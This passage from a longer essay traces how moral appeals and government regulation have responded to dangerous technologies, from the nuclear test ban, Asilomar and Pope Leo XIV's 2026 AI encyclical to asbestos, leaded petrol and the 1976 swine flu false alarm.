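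But the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to add to the stations, so they left underground testing out of the treaty, along with the proposal most clearly traceable to Pugwash. Both governments also had other reasons to want an agreement. In 1954 an American test showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash, and one of the crew died. Researchers later found radioactive strontium in children's teeth, which angered parents. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis frightened both leaders. Private contacts among scientists probably made the negotiations easier, but the manifesto seems unlikely to have produced a treaty without the fallout and the crisis.

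The treaty also required much less of governments than Russell had asked for. They could continue testing underground, and they carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France and China, which still wanted to test in the atmosphere, refused to sign. Fallout did drop sharply, which was a real benefit, and the three governments were willing to accept the restrictions this required.

### Is there a nuclear taboo?

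No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that moral revulsion is an important reason. If she is right, the scientists, the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the protesters of the 1950s achieved much more than their failed petitions suggest, though it took years.

Tannenwald argues that fear of retaliation can explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union, but not so easily why it spared enemies that had no nuclear weapons. It did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, where it lost more than 58,000 soldiers and eventually the war, or against Iraq in 1991. In records of private discussions, she found that President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed in 1953 that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" surrounding atomic weapons, which suggests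 that it was restraining them.

Sceptics reply that nuclear weapons were often not much use. American advisers who studied the question in 1966 found few good targets for them in Vietnam and warned that using them might provoke the Soviet Union or China. Before the war with Iraq, General Colin Powell ordered a similar study, which found that destroying a single dispersed armoured division would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. Leaders may also have worried about setting a precedent. That is a prudent reason for restraint, but it might not hold if a bomb ever seemed useful enough.

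*Atomic Aversion* (2013), by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, tested whether the American public holds a taboo against using nuclear weapons. It asked people to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a Syrian laboratory, which the United States could destroy with either conventional or nuclear missiles. Both attacks would kill about 1,000 civilians, but the chances of success varied between groups. When both attacks had a 90% chance, about 19% of people preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional attack had only a 45% chance, about 51% did. A true taboo should make people refuse even when breaking it would be useful, and many did not.

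In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino recreated the choice Truman had faced. In their story, Iran sinks an American ship and kills 2,403 people, the same number as died at Pearl Harbor, and the United States invades. After heavy losses, it can either march on Tehran and lose about 20,000 more soldiers, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. Different groups of participants read about different attacks on Mashhad.

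| Attack on Mashhad | Iranian civilians killed | Share who preferred it to the ground war |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 55.6% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 47.7% |
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67.3% |

Support for an attack was 12 percentage points lower when it used a nuclear weapon instead of conventional bombs that caused the same number of deaths, so people had some aversion to the weapon itself. Raising the death toll twentyfold lowered support by only 8 points. Both differences are imprecise because the groups were fairly small, but the aversion looks much too weak to call a taboo. When Sagan and Valentino asked whether people would approve of the nuclear attack if the president had already ordered it, about 59% said yes, whichever death toll they had read.

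The people surveyed would not have had to live with the result of their answers. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found in a later experiment that vivid descriptions of what a nuclear attack does to its victims reduced support for such an attack. Tannenwald's evidence is also about leaders, who have to consider their advisers, their allies and their place in history. The experiments suggest that public opinion could not be relied on to stop a president who wanted to use the bomb in a bloody war, but they don't show that presidents have felt free to use it. Decades of condemnation have probably made leaders more reluctant to use the bomb, but deterrence has always been present too, and nobody knows how leaders would behave if it offered a clear military advantage and no risk of retaliation.

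### Two appeals to biologists

In 1971 the American biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Another scientist telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments that combined the DNA of different species. Scientists appear to have complied almost completely.

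In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume experiments with recombinant DNA. They ranked experiments by risk and matched each level with precautions, such as sealed cabinets and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. They advised against the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research in the United States, made similar rules a condition of its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California tried a gene treatment on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and the NIH withdrew some of his funding.

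Asilomar is the clearest success in this history, though its circumstances were unusually favourable. Few laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders knew one another, and the pause delayed scientists' careers by months instead of ending them. Biologists also had a selfish reason to cooperate, because they feared that Congress would write stricter rules if they did nothing. The appeal had to work alone for less than two years before funding rules backed it up. It did not stop the Soviet Union from secretly applying genetic engineering to biological weapons, which the Soviets had promised by treaty not to develop.

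The NIH relaxed its rules starting in the late 1970s, as the experiments came to look much safer than Berg had feared. Asilomar was therefore close to a false alarm, and scientists never had to keep heeding the appeal when doing so meant giving up something very valuable.

Human gene editing was a harder test. By 2015 a method called CRISPR had made it far cheaper to alter DNA, and the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines already forbade implanting gene-edited embryos but set no penalty. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to alter the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had told him they disapproved,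 but none warned the public.

Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally, and gave two colleagues lighter sentences. In 2021 China made implanting gene-edited embryos a specific crime, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. By then girls had already been born from embryos he had edited, and nobody can reverse the changes to their DNA.

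He Jiankui had attended scientific meetings and knew what his colleagues thought, so he did not act out of ignorance. Almost every other scientist with the same skills had held back, but this kind of appeal fails if a single person ignores it. This is the unilateralist's curse again, and it gets worse as a technology becomes cheaper and more people can use it. Even if each of 200 laboratories independently had a 99% chance of respecting an appeal (an invented number), the chance that all of them complied would be about 13%.

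### "Magnifica Humanitas"

Pope Leo XIV published his encyclical on AI on 25 May 2026. The Vatican had discussed AI in an earlier document, *Antiqua et Nova*, but an encyclical carries the full weight of the Church's social teaching, as Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas* explains. Leo addressed the encyclical to all Christians and spoke of the value of every human being, so he was not relying only on Catholics' obedience.

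Leo asks the most of governments. "It is not enough to invoke ethics in the abstract," he writes, calling for strong laws, independent oversight and politicians who do not give up their responsibility. He wants public oversight of how companies use data, and very strict limits on AI in war to avoid an arms race. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) highlights his demand that responsibility be clear at every stage, from the people who design a military system to those who rely on it to make decisions.

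The pope wants companies to make their supply chains transparent, check the ethics of their own business, and cooperate across digital platforms to prevent exploitation. He also tells them that making AI more moral is not enough if only a few people decide what counts as moral. He repeatedly asks developers and politicians to slow down and think, according to PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*. He asks less of ordinary people, mainly that they become informed users and help decide what the technology is for.

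Leo leaves enforcement to governments. According to a Georgetown University interview, bishops' conferences, universities, schools and hospitals are supposed to put an encyclical into practice within the Church. This gives him some practical influence, since a Catholic hospital can refuse to buy a system that fails his test, but none over a company whose customers are outside the Church.

David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, welcomed the encyclical in *The Pope’s Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. He thinks the world badly needs a voice of reason and justice to fill a vacuum in leadership. He reads the text as an updated statement of corporate social responsibility, the idea that companies owe something to people other than their shareholders, and says that its passages on war rest on established international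 law. But he also notes that chief executives have largely stopped talking about social issues, which suggests that voluntary commitments don't last long once they go out of fashion. He adds that Ukraine uses AI in its drones to resist a Russian invasion, and that few people would deny it those weapons. A medieval lord under siege could have justified using crossbowmen on the same grounds.

In *The Catholic Church has had its own governance failures*, published in the Jesuit magazine *America*, Hurley (2026) argues that a Church that failed for decades to stop priests from abusing children can still advise others on governance, because it has learned what happens when an organisation polices itself. In 1985 the Doyle Report described the abuse as widespread. In 1993 Pope John Paul II treated it mainly as a sin and complained about sensational reporting. The bishops adopted serious reforms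 only after the *Boston Globe* exposed the scale of the problem in 2002. Hurley thinks Leo understands this, since Leo thanks journalists for helping the Church to reform.

Hurley's history is also strong evidence about moral authority in general. The Church had clear teaching against the abuse, and its leaders had real power over the priests, but secrecy and deference kept the leaders from acting until outsiders forced them to. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic whom Leo invited to speak at the launch, similarly said that every leading AI company has incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, however sincere its staff are.

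Jacobin's *The Human Soul of the Fight to Control AI* (2026) argues that Leo identifies unjust structures clearly but names few organised groups able to confront them, partly because he consulted less widely than Pope Francis did. The criticism is fair, though an encyclical that named a party or a movement might have lost some of its wide audience.

That audience has listened. By September, Bill Gates and a congressman from Silicon Valley had endorsed the encyclical (McLellan, 2026, *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*). Some commentators claim more. CSIS's *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI* argues that Leo exposed a lack of leadership in the United States, and Hale (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV to the World's Governments*, says the encyclical was having an effect in Washington by early June. The lawyer Hengesbaugh, in *How Pope Leo's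 encyclical letter could influence emerging global AI regulation*, says only that it "may" influence regulation by strengthening calls that others are already making. His caution seems right, because it is hard to find a law that resulted from the encyclical.

The best American evidence comes from the National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*. Anthony Granado, who meets politicians on behalf of the US bishops, found them excited about the pope, and legislative staff in Minnesota asked for a study group on the encyclical. But Granado said there was still no federal AI legislation. A bill to protect children online, which the bishops support, had 76 co-sponsors in the Senate but had been stalled there since 2025. In Minnesota, legislators passed a bishop-backed law on children's social media accounts and rejected another that would have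 kept minors from using chatbots for recreation. Neither result is much evidence of the encyclical's influence, because Minnesota's regular session ends in mid-May and the encyclical came out on May 25.

A spokesman said the European Commission "could not agree more" with Leo about the need for a robust legal framework, around the time that legislators voted to postpone some of the duties in the AI Act, as Camara (2026) reports in *EU Says Pope Leo's AI Vision Mirrors Europe's Own Rules*. The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons has 130 states in favour of binding rules, but Human Rights Watch was already reporting that number the day after the encyclical came out.

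Most of this evidence comes from the first three or four months after publication, which is a short time to judge by. The NIH took sixteen months to turn the advice from Asilomar into funding rules, and the test ban came eight years after Russell's manifesto. Leo has also continued to appeal to politicians, asking Catholic legislators in August to establish oversight of AI (Arocho Esteves, 2026, *Pope urges lawmakers to protect families as AI reshapes daily life*). So far he has changed what politicians talk about, and perhaps made it easier for some of them to support rules they already favoured.

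### When people listen

The appeals that worked asked people to give up something they could do without. In the earlier example of ten companies, a fine had to exceed 4 units of profit before a company would hold back. Shame can have the same effect if the company values its reputation at more than 4 units. Berg's colleagues valued the respect of other biologists more than a few months of experiments, but a lord defending his castle cared far more about keeping it than about what the bishops thought of him.

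Moral appeals also had more effect when the audience depended on the speaker. Biologists needed one another to review their papers and recommend their grants, so a colleague's disapproval could hurt them, whereas crossbowmen depended on kings for their wages. The successful requests were specific enough for everyone to see who had complied. Berg named the experiments he wanted stopped, and the atomic scientists told Congress which bill to reject, but nobody could show that a government had failed to "settle all disputes peacefully" until a war had started.

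Even then, restraint was safest when someone soon made it a rule, as the NIH did, or when a few cheats could do little damage. Voluntary commitments by AI companies have neither protection. The companies are competing for enormous profits, they depend far more on investors and customers than on a pope, and one careless developer might be enough to cause a disaster. Leo seems to have understood this, since he mainly asks for laws. The success of his appeal will therefore depend on how governments respond.

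## How quickly governments have acted on warnings

Governments, unlike a pope, can ban a product and punish anyone who keeps selling it. For asbestos and leaded petrol, however, the regulatory lag (the time between an early warning and effective official action) was close to a century, and governments had the power to act for most of that time. If governments reliably acted soon after the first credible evidence of harm, people could sensibly leave dangerous technologies to them.

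### Fourteen histories of delay

The best-known evidence comes from *Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001). The European Environment Agency, an EU body that informs policymakers, asked specialists to write the histories of fourteen hazards, including X-rays, overfishing and mad cow disease. Each specialist had to say when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others then did or failed to do, what the costs and benefits were, and what later decision-makers could learn.

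*Twelve late lessons*, the European Environment Agency chapter that draws the cases together, found that effective action in many cases came years or decades after someone had identified the problem, and in some more than a century after. The question about costs and benefits proved the hardest to answer, and the chapter does not try to reduce the answers to a single figure. It also found that institutions varied on both continents, with no simple contrast between a cautious Europe and a reckless America.

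Ignorance explains some of the delay. Before 1974 nobody suspected that the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans could damage the ozone layer, so officials had no warning to act on. More often, somebody knew about the danger but the information did not reach the people in charge, or they discounted it. Officials also treated a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety, even when nobody had looked for harm.

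British vets identified mad cow disease, or BSE, in 1986. The agriculture ministry's early position relied partly on the belief that cows did not pass the disease to their calves, but research to check this began only in 1989 and eventually showed that they did. Scrapie, a related sheep disease, was a favoured explanation for the outbreak, but experiments on whether cattle could catch it did not begin until 1996. Meanwhile the government kept reassuring the public that there was no evidence of danger.

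Better research would not have been enough. The agency's director wrote in the preface to the 2001 report that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information. Prevention places a visible burden on particular people straight away, whereas the harm from doing nothing is uncertain and usually falls on others later. This is his interpretation of fourteen histories, not a measurement, but Madison expected the same of factions, and the history of asbestos fits it well.

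### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire and insulates well. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, named asbestos work among the dusty trades that were plainly injuring workers' lungs. A government medical inspector had looked at the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, jagged particles. Deane's warning appeared in an official publication that circulated widely among politicians. Nobody refuted it, but they ignored it, according to *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the report.

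In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient who had died of lung disease after fourteen years in an asbestos factory. The man had said that ten people worked in his room when he started and that he was the only one still alive. The inquiry did not check this and left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. Murray may have contributed to that decision by also saying that employers now took more trouble to keep the dust down, so the disease was less likely.

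People defended asbestos this way for decades, and it was very hard to prove them wrong because the diseases take between 10 and 40 years to appear. By the time doctors could count the victims of one level of dust, factories had usually reduced it, and the industry could say that the new level was safe. Testing that claim would take another 20 to 40 years. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna". Visitors who met cheerful, healthy pensioners at a factory's annual party were also misled, because the workers who had died were missing from the group.

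By 1918, before the danger was certain, some insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers because they had money at stake. In Britain, the government inspectors Merewether and Price examined 363 workers and reported in 1930 that a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Among those with at least 20 years in the job, 66% had it. The British government responded the following year with the world's first asbestos dust rules.

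But the rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, while the people who installed insulation often breathed more dust than factory workers did. Inspectors brought only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. Meanwhile, the evidence got worse. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at a Rochdale factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. He published the finding even though the company's directors tried to stop him. In 1960 researchers in South Africa described 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare and deadly cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. All but two of the patients had been near asbestos, some only because they had played on waste dumps as children.

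New British asbestos rules in 1969 still took no account of cancer. In 1982 a television documentary followed Alice Jefferson, who was dying of mesothelioma at 47 after working in an asbestos plant for a few months. The government responded by carrying out recommendations an official committee had made three years earlier. It banned blue and brown asbestos from 1986 and white asbestos, or chrysotile, in 1999.

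The length of the British lag depends on which warning starts the clock and which action stops it.

| Warning | Years to the 1931 rules | Years to the 1969 rules | Years to the 1999 ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deane's report, 1898 | 33 | 71 | 101 |
| Merewether and Price's study, 1930 | 1 | 39 | 69 |
| South African mesothelioma study, 1960 | – | 9 | 39 |

The government acted within a year of getting good evidence, and the 1931 rules would even pass Liu's strict test, because they changed an enforceable obligation. But inspectors hardly ever enforced that obligation, so it did little for the workers, and the later dates are a better guide to how quickly the government acted. Even if only the discovery of mesothelioma justified a complete ban, the government took another 39 years to impose one.

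Governments were slow to ban asbestos partly because it was useful. It prevented fires and made brakes more reliable, and in 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* described outlawing it entirely as "ludicrous". But some American oil refineries had used mineral wool instead since the 1940s, and substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands, which Gee and Greenberg cite, estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected by 2030 and saved 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. Greenpeace had an interest in a high estimate, but the long delay between exposure and disease makes a large effect plausible. Mesothelioma still killed more than 2,000 people a year in Britain in the early 2020s, over two decades after the ban there.

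The EU gave its members until 1 January 2005 to end the use of chrysotile asbestos but let some chlorine factories keep using it in their equipment. The last of these exemptions ended only in July 2025, according to Kazan-Allen's *Chronology of Asbestos Bans and Restrictions*. A few governments have reversed their decisions or failed to carry them out. Mongolia banned several types of asbestos in 2010 and lifted the ban the next year so that power plants and other industries could use it. Thailand's cabinet approved a ban in 2011, but the country never passed the law to carry it out.

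### The American asbestos ban

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most asbestos products in 1989, but the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the ban two years later. The law required the EPA to choose the least burdensome adequate remedy, and the court ruled that the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. Congress removed that requirement in 2016, but the legal scholar Rothschild (2024) says the problems that led the court to reject the ban have continued to hinder the agency. Rothschild thinks Democrats struck the wrong bargain with Republicans over the reform.

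The EPA tried again in March 2024 with a narrower rule. It phases out chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still used in the country, from products such as gaskets, brakes and chlorine factory equipment. A new administration began to reconsider the rule in 2025 but dropped the effort that July, according to *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, by the lawyer Gelman (2026). Industry groups told the Fifth Circuit that the rule went too far, while a steelworkers' union and public health groups complained that it didn't go far enough.

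On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed all of these challenges. Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, held that no petitioner had properly shown that the rule harmed it or its members, so the court had no power to decide the case. The ban, which the EPA issued 33 years after the same court's earlier ruling, therefore stands. But the judges did not say whether the rule was lawful, and another panel of the court had recently struck down a similar EPA rule on its merits. The ban also does nothing about the asbestos already in American buildings.

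The American record is better in one respect than the date of the ban suggests, because asbestos use had already fallen sharply. In 1973 the Fifth Circuit upheld a claim by a sick insulation worker, which opened the way for many thousands of lawsuits. American asbestos consumption fell from about 800,000 tonnes that year to a few hundred tonnes by the early 2020s. Lawsuits and the fear of them did much of what a ban would have done. But they worked only because people had already fallen ill, and they would be little use against a technology that left nobody alive to bring a lawsuit.

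### Leaded petrol

Unlike asbestos, which was in wide use before anyone could prove how deadly it was, lead had been known to be poisonous since antiquity. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. The European Environment Agency's *Lessons from health hazards* dates the early warnings about the danger to the public to 1922–1925. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In October 1924 five workers died at a New Jersey refinery where they had been making the compound, some after becoming delirious.

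Governments acted quickly on leaded gasoline. Several cities and states restricted it, and in May 1925 the US Surgeon General called a conference where producers agreed to suspend sales. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed. Collingridge described the same problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980.

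A committee of experts had about seven months to study leaded gasoline. It examined some 250 people in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers, and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban as long as producers followed safety rules. It could not rule out slow harm from small doses, so it recommended further research with public money, which Congress did not provide. For the next four decades, most of the research came from scientists paid by the industry, and one of them, Robert Kehoe, became the leading American authority on lead.

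The government acted within months but reached the wrong conclusion. A quick official response can delay correction if it reassures people too soon, because later critics then have to challenge an official finding as well as an industry. Midgley himself had shown that alcohol was an alternative way to prevent engine knock, but General Motors could not patent it.

The consensus began to break in 1965, when the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. Senators questioned him and Kehoe at hearings the next year. The government eventually acted partly because lead ruined catalytic converters, which car makers began fitting in the mid-1970s to meet new limits on smog. The EPA also ordered cuts on health grounds, and a federal court upheld them in 1976 after the producers sued. The main American phase-down took until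 1995, and a complete ban for road vehicles followed in 1996, 71 years after the Surgeon General's conference.

Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78%. Reducing lead in petrol accounted for much of the drop, and reducing it in food cans also contributed. Most of the EU stopped selling leaded petrol in 2000, but more than 100 countries were still using it when the United Nations began a campaign against it in 2002. Algeria was the last country to stop, in July 2021.

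By 1996, other countries had shown that lead was harmful and that cars ran well without it, so scientific doubt cannot explain the final decades of leaded gasoline. Some refineries needed expensive new equipment to make unleaded gasoline. In 2010 Innospec, a company that made the additive tetraethyl lead, also admitted to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

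### Comparing countries

Two products could be unrepresentative, and histories of single countries do little to explain why some governments act before others. In *Asbestos, leaded petrol, and other aberrations*, Coad, Biggi and Giuliani (2021) collected by hand the years in which countries acted on six threats. The measures were bans on leaded petrol, asbestos, the pesticide DDT, smoking in public places and plastic bags, and a requirement to wear seatbelts.

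Researchers found that rich countries often did not act earlier than poor ones, and that how early a country acted on one threat was not strongly related to how early it acted on another. The United States, for example, banned leaded petrol for road vehicles four years before most of the EU, but finished its asbestos rule 19 years after the EU's deadline.

A government's good record on one danger is therefore weak grounds for trusting it with the next, which matters to anyone who plans to wait. The data are limited, however, because a ban is easy for a country with no asbestos mines or factories. An early date may reflect how little the country had to give up rather than good judgement. The year of a ban also doesn't show whether anyone enforced it, as Britain's dust rules and Thailand's missing law show.

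Lin, Chien and colleagues, in *Implementation of National Policies for a Total Asbestos Ban*, looked more closely at asbestos. They started with 108 countries that had used it, excluded nine that had banned it before 1989, and followed the remaining 99 until February 2018. To study how long countries took to adopt a total ban, they used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. The method can include countries that still had no ban when the study ended, even though their full waiting time is unknown.

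The study tested whether countries adopted a total ban sooner if they had ratified two treaties, the International Labour Organization's convention on asbestos and the Basel Convention on hazardous waste. Neither treaty requires such a ban. The 26 countries that had ratified both took an average of 8.9 years to adopt one, compared with 16.9 years for the 73 that had ratified one or neither. After allowing for the quality of government, the hazard ratio was 41.8, meaning that at any given moment a country that had ratified both was about 42 times as likely to adopt a ban as one that had not. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 383.3, so the direction of the relationship is fairly clear but its size is very uncertain.

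Lin and colleagues also used the World Bank's score for government effectiveness, which rates the quality of public services and the civil service. They report that each extra point was associated with a 127% increase in the hazard ratio (confidence interval 13% to 354%), and conclude that effective government reinforced the treaties. This need not contradict Coad and colleagues, because a rich country can have an ineffective government, and a factor that speeds up asbestos bans may not speed up action on plastic bags.

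It is harder to say whether the treaties caused the bans. A government that already wants to ban asbestos has little reason not to ratify a convention about it, so ratification may only show which governments were already willing. Probably the treaties helped bring about some bans, and willing governments were also more likely to ratify. Treaties bring technical guidance, reporting deadlines and some embarrassment for governments that lag behind, which would help officials who already wanted to act.

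Of 143 countries that consumed asbestos between 2003 and 2007, 44 had banned it. The average death rate from mesothelioma was 4.59 per million people in the countries with bans and 1.83 in those without. These figures do not show that bans cause deaths or fail to prevent them.

Bans cannot explain why countries that had them recorded more mesothelioma deaths in the early 2000s. The disease appears about 40 years after a person first breathes in asbestos fibres, so those deaths mostly reflect asbestos used in the 1960s, long before nearly all of the bans. Countries that used a lot of asbestos early had many victims by the end of the twentieth century, which gave their governments a reason to ban it. Countries with bans also tended to have better health services, which are more likely to diagnose a rare cancer and record it correctly, and this accounts for some of the difference.

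Evidence that asbestos kills was available to every government by the 1960s, but many seem to have acted only when enough of their own citizens were dying for their own doctors to notice. A country that lacks the institutions to count its victims may keep using asbestos because it seems to have no victims. Bans in neighbouring countries can help, since in Europe they spread roughly from the Nordic countries to the west of the continent and then to the rest. *Trends and the Economic Effect of Asbestos Bans* (2018) finds that countries have reduced their consumption faster over time, so later governments seem to have learned something from earlier ones.

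### Cases chosen because action came late

The main objection to this evidence is that the European Environment Agency mostly chose cases in which governments had acted late, so the long delays are unsurprising. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the agency's second volume, acknowledge that the cases in the first volume were all failures to act on a warning. The precautionary principle is the idea that people should act to reduce a serious possible harm before they have full proof of it. The agency's 2013 summary of the second volume describes the project as illustrating "how damaging and costly the misuse or neglect of the precautionary principle" can be.

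The evidence lacks a base rate, the share of all credible warnings that governments handle badly. Fourteen slow responses out of 20 warnings would be alarming, but 14 out of 2,000 would suggest that governments are very good at handling them. To find the base rate, researchers would need to list every credible warning from some past period, including forgotten ones, and trace what happened after each. They could easily miss successes, because historians seldom write about disasters that did not happen. Americans remember their government's refusal to approve thalidomide partly because the drug did so much harm in other countries.

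The 2001 report describes one quick response in its introduction. In September 1854 the doctor John Snow traced an outbreak of cholera in London to a public water pump, and local officials removed its handle the day after he spoke to them. The outbreak was already fading, so this may have saved few lives. Snow had asked for something cheap that the officials could reverse in minutes, whereas banning asbestos threatened a whole industry. Governments probably respond faster when a remedy costs little and nobody powerful opposes it. If so, they will be slowest with technologies that make a lot of money.

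The delays still disprove the stronger forms of the case for waiting, such as the claim that a government will act once it has the power and a credible warning. Britain was slow to act on asbestos even though the first warning came from the government's own inspector. But such cases cannot be used to estimate *p*, the probability that an authority acts in time, which the earlier calculation needed. People who put *p* at 0.9 and people who put it at 0.3 could both accept every date in the agency's report.

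The cases are also a poor guide to how fast governments would respond to a sudden danger. Asbestos and lead harmed people slowly, and a society can survive decades of such harm before acting. A danger visible within weeks might get a much faster response, but it might also leave no time for a second attempt if the first response failed.

### Four false alarms in eighty-eight

Defenders of slow government also reply that officials who reacted quickly to every warning would restrict many harmless things. Such a false alarm can deprive people of a useful product for years. While preparing its first report, the agency asked industry representatives for examples of false alarms, but decided that none it received were suitable.

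Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, compiled a list of 88 alleged false alarms by searching the writings of people who complained about overregulation and interviewing experts. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if the authorities had taken regulatory action against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk.

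Only four cases qualified:

- In 1971 the US government had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease, southern corn leaf blight, to do as much damage as it had the year before.
- In 1976 it tried to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 it required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder tumours in rats by a mechanism that does not seem to matter in people.
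- From the late 1960s until the 1980s, it held back approval for treating food with radiation, which kills germs and which later reviews found safe for consumers.

Only the decisions on saccharin and food irradiation restricted a product. In the other two cases the government did too much of something else.

About a third of the 88 alleged false alarms turned out to be real risks, and another third were still unsettled. In most of the rest, regulators had never acted, or the critics had looked at only one of several risks. The concern that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism was groundless, for example, but it did not count as a false alarm because health agencies had kept recommending the vaccine.

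Four of the 88 cases, or about 5%, were false alarms, but this is not the chance that a precautionary rule will prove unnecessary. The list contains only cases that critics had complained about, and including the unsettled ones makes the result look more certain than it is. Among the cases settled as real or false risks, about 29 were real and four were false, so roughly one in eight was a false alarm. If every unsettled case also proved harmless, false alarms would make up more than a third of the original 88.

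In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) thought counting false alarms was an excellent idea but that Hansen and colleagues had used poor criteria to decide which risks were real. He complained that they treated deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. For instance, regulators might assume that children swallow a certain amount of contaminated soil, and the study took this assumed exposure as evidence that the danger from dioxin was real. He also objected that they treated statistical associations, some of them ambiguous, as proof of cause. Such criteria could label a risk real even if it did not exist, which might be why the study found so few false alarms.

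The criticism is reasonable, and some examples in Hansen and Tickner's later chapter support it. Critics had said that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, lakes and crops. The chapter classes it as a real risk because a government programme found damage in certain highly sensitive forests, mainly spruce and fir at high altitude. The damage shows there was some risk, but someone could accept that finding and still think the public had been far too worried. The study's definition leaves out cases where the danger is real but the response is much too strong.

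Nuclear power is a harder case. Some critics argue that excessive fear of it left the United States dependent on fossil fuels, whose smoke kills people. Hansen and Tickner reply that high costs had already stopped most new orders before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and that nuclear waste and major accidents are real risks. They are right about the timing, but this doesn't settle whether tighter rules on nuclear power prevented more deaths than they caused.

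Cox's criticism gives good reason to think that there were more than four false alarms, but he did not offer his own count, and his criticism does not show how many more there were. It also does not show that governments usually overreact, because an alleged false alarm remains unproven when the evidence on both sides is weak.

### What a false alarm cost

The swine flu programme was probably the most harmful of the four, and it shows how fast a government can move. In late January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918–1919 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the country. Congress approved $135 million for it with little debate.

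Officials suspended the programme that December, after about 40 million people had received the vaccine. The expected epidemic had not appeared, and doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis, including six deaths. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people than among others. The programme cost the federal government more than $100 million, and more than 4,000 lawsuits followed.

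These losses were serious, but far smaller than the 34,000 victims whom an earlier asbestos ban might have spared in the Netherlands alone. It would be unfair to generalise from one of the worst delays and one of the better-known false alarms. Still, officials learned within one winter that they had been wrong about the flu and could stop at once, whereas nobody could remove asbestos fibres from a worker's lungs. A mistaken restriction can last much longer, as it did with food irradiation, and its victims, like patients who die waiting for a new drug, are hard to identify.

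In 1976 the government also had an option between acting and waiting. One member of its vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, because he was uneasy about injecting 200 million people with anything they might not need. The committee never properly discussed the idea. Its supporters could have cited an experiment in England in which the virus gave volunteers only minor symptoms. But the head of the Center for Disease Control and some of his colleagues feared that flu would spread faster than anyone could distribute the doses, as it had in 1957, when only about a quarter of the vaccine reached people before the main outbreaks began.

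## Whether disasters produce effective rules

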